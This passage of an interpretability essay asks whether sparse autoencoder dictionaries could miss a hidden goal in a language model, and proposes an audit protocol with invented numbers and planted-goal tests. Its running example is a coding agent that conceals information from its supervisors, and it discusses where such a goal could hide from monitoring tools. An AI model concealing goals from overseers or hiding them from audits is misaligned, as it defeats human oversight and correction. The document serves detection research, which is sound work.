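The direction $v$ stands for something that recurs in all reasoning text, such as a common word. The vector $r$ is random, changes from one occurrence to the next, and spreads evenly over $m$ directions perpendicular to $v$ and to one another. Its average squared length is 1. The dictionary is ideal, with one latent for each direction. A TopK code then keeps the $k$ largest components, and the expected share of the varying part that it keeps is at most

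$$\frac{k}{m}\left(2\ln(2m) + 2\right)$$

On average, each direction holds $1/m$ of the squared length. In expectation, the largest of $m$ random components holds at most $2\ln(2m)+2$ times that amount, and $k$ components together hold at most $k$ times as much as the largest.

The bound is loose because most components the code keeps are smaller than the largest one. The last column below gives the approximate share, calculated directly with the same random model.

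| Directions $m$ | Active latents $k$ | Upper bound | Calculated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 64 | 14% | 6% |
| 3,583 | 64 | 35% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 64 | above 100% | 33% |

The first two rows need an activation with more than 10,000 numbers. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584, which leaves at most 3,583 directions besides the cue. With that many directions and 64 active latents, the bound is already weak, and with 1,000 directions it rules nothing out. The calculated shares are still low, and they would be lower in practice because most of the active latents would represent other things.

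An L1 penalty treats the cue and the varying part just as unequally. Suppose the cue is as strong as the varying part ($a = b$), the penalty weight $\lambda$ is a tenth of $b$, and $m$ is 3,583. The cue keeps 95% of its strength, while the varying part keeps at most 0.3% of its squared length.

The bound supports the idea that a dictionary loses the details of how a goal plays out in each situation, but it doesn't show that the dictionary loses the goal itself. The varying part in the model has nothing in common from one occurrence to the next, whereas a goal that favours the same outcome everywhere should leave something in common across situations. If the language model represents that common element along one direction, it plays the role of the cue. With 64 active latents and 3,583 directions, the code keeps the cue even when its squared length is only about 0.16% of the varying part's.

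A trained dictionary can also learn latents for combinations that recur often, such as one typical way of wording a vague report. It would then keep more of the varying part than the ideal dictionary does, but split across latents for different situations, as in the scattered-signal hypothesis.

### The argument that a goal has room to hide

The argument for the missing-signal hypothesis starts with arithmetic. If a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, the error has room for

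$$\frac{0.20}{0.001} = 200$$

perpendicular signals that each account for 0.1% of the variance. A goal would need only one of them.

A signal of this size can matter. If activations typically lie 100 units from their average and the gradient has length 0.5, the length used in the earlier example, a signal with 0.1% of the variance that is present on half of the tokens could multiply the odds of one next token over another by up to about 24.

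Sparsity also works against small signals. If 100 active latents explain 80% of the variance, each explains 0.8% on average. The goal's signal would explain 0.4% on the tokens where it is present, so stronger latents could easily crowd it out. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another way to lose a signal. In its theoretical model, an SAE shrinks the features that share their dimensions with many others, and some of them vanish.

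Rare signals need even less room, because the FVU averages over all tokens.

The room for missing signals also grows with the model. In an activation with 3,584 numbers, 20% of the variance is as much as about 700 average directions carry, and in one with 10,000 numbers, it is as much as 2,000 carry. But the same arithmetic would allow 200 missing signals about punctuation, so it doesn't make a hidden goal likely without some reason to think that a dictionary would miss that particular signal.

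### A goal used in many contexts should be frequent

One reply is that dictionaries find common features first, and a goal that operates across many situations should be common. The recovery rule of Peng and colleagues supports this in theory, and persona latents support it in practice. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates their misalignment latents, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. These characters are common in pretraining text, so a dictionary trained on that text has latents for them.

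The relevant frequency is how often the goal appears in the dictionary's training text, which can be very different from how often it appears in the agent's work. Suppose a goal affects one token in 10,000 of a coding agent's transcripts, and such transcripts make up a thousandth of the SAE's training text. The goal then affects one token in 10 million of that text, about the lowest rate at which Gao and colleagues expected a latent to survive. A goal that arose late in training, and that no web page describes, would be rarer still.

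An SAE may miss even common features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial data in which all 3,200 features were equally common. Three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. Whether an SAE recovers a feature depends on the design and on how much the feature stands out from the others.

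The strongest objection is that splitting and absorption affect common features too, so a frequent goal can still be scattered, even though it is less likely to be missing than a rare one.

### Much of the error is linearly predictable

The next reply relies on the linear maps of Engels and colleagues, which predicted a large part of the dictionary's error from the activation. An investigator might use such maps to recover most of what the dictionary missed.

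Even if a linear map predicts half of an error that is 20% of the activation's variance, the other 10% still has room for 100 signals of 0.1% each. We also can't tell from the map's overall score whether it recovers one particular signal. A signal with 0.1% of the activation's variance makes up 0.5% of the error's variance, so the share of the error's variance that the map explains differs by only half a percentage point between recovering the signal perfectly and missing it entirely.

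Even if the error can be predicted, it is still unlabelled. The map produces another vector of several thousand numbers, with no indication of which direction matters. The evidence for the reply also comes from small models, the largest of which was Gemma 2 9B.

### A probe can read what a dictionary misses

The best-supported reply is that a search for a goal doesn't have to rely on the dictionary. The probe on harmful intent scored 0.999 on new kinds of data, and a linear probe takes little compute to train and run. If a goal has a linear signal anywhere in the activation, a probe can find it, even if that signal lies in the dictionary's error.

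The probe needs labelled examples, though, and an investigator can collect them only for a goal they already suspect, such as concealment. Testing might also produce no examples of a well-hidden goal if the model behaves differently only after release.

A dictionary can suggest what to look for, as the top-100 list from GPT-4o shows. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues expect SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures. Even together, the two tools would miss a goal that nobody has thought of and that the dictionary doesn't show. Neither the probing results nor the persona results measure how large this gap is.

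The evidence for larger models is also uneven, since the persona results cover GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B but both probing comparisons used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Probing probably remains an option for larger models, because probes need no large dictionary. It's less clear whether larger models represent their own goals in a way that lets a linear probe generalise, and tests on a user's intent don't settle this.

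### No goal found in the reconstruction error so far

No published study appears to have located a goal in the reconstruction error. The experiment on harmful intent by Smith and colleagues came closest, because it found that probes did worse on the reconstruction than on the activation. But it concerned a property of the prompt, and they did not report a probe on the error itself. The workspace experiment by Gurnee and colleagues did not examine reconstruction errors.

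This is weak evidence that goals don't lie in the error, because few researchers seem to have looked there. The persona studies examined only latents, so they could not have found a goal in the error.

### An audit protocol

An investigator who suspects that a model has a particular goal can use a dictionary and a series of tests to tell the two hypotheses apart. The example is again a coding agent that may keep its supervisors uninformed, and all the numbers are invented.

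**Collecting varied cases.** The investigator labels moments when the agent concealed something, and matching moments when it was honest, across several kinds of situation. The investigator keeps one whole kind out of training, as in the earlier check for a shared direction. If that kind has 200 concealing and 200 honest moments, an AUROC near 0.9 has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way.

**The investigator probes the activation, the reconstruction and the error separately**, using the same examples and layer for all three. Each probe should be able to weigh several tokens, since the signal may not be on the last one. Before probing the error, the investigator fits a linear map from the reconstruction to the error and subtracts its prediction. This removes the parts of already represented features that remain in the error, like the 10% in the earlier example.

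The table gives AUROC values on the kind of situation that training left out.

| Input to the probe | Result that suggests a missing signal | Result that suggests a scattered signal |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Reconstruction | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Error, after the subtraction | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Best single latent | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Family of 25 latents | 0.62 | 0.88 |

If probes on the reconstruction and on the corrected error both score high, the model may carry the signal redundantly. If the probe on the activation scores near 0.5, the investigator should try other layers and tokens before drawing conclusions about the dictionary.

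**The investigator can test families instead of single latents.** They assemble a family on the training cases, as described earlier, and plot its score as it grows from one latent to several dozen. A steadily rising score suggests scattering, while a score that levels off far below that of the probe on the reconstruction suggests that the search missed members. The comparison should include random families of the same size, drawn from latents that are about equally active, because Vetter and colleagues could judge their chosen latents only against random ones. Inserting the words that most strongly activate the family into honest transcripts shows whether it merely detects vocabulary.

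The investigator intervenes in both directions, steering the honest agent with the family and removing the family from the concealing agent. If the corrected error carries the signal, the restoration test from the previous section shows whether the model uses it. The investigator can also steer without a latent, using the direction that the error probe found.

**Comparing the model with an earlier version** needs no labels, so it is the only step that can suggest a goal nobody suspected. The investigator runs both versions on the same transcripts and ranks latents by how much their activity changes. The investigator also compares the average error vectors. If they differ, the difference is a direction to steer with, even though no latent describes it. After long or broad training, the two models may differ so much that an ordinary SAE no longer fits both. For such cases, Wang and colleagues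 suggest crosscoders, dictionaries that can learn features for two models together.

**Planted goals can test the audit.** A colleague trains copies of the model with goals that the investigator doesn't know, and the investigator runs the whole protocol on these copies and on unchanged ones. Suppose the investigator finds 8 of 10 planted goals and raises a false alarm on 2 of 10 unchanged copies. With only ten planted goals, the true detection rate could be as low as about 45%. That rate would also apply only to goals like the planted ones, and a goal that developed by itself during months of training may be harder to find.
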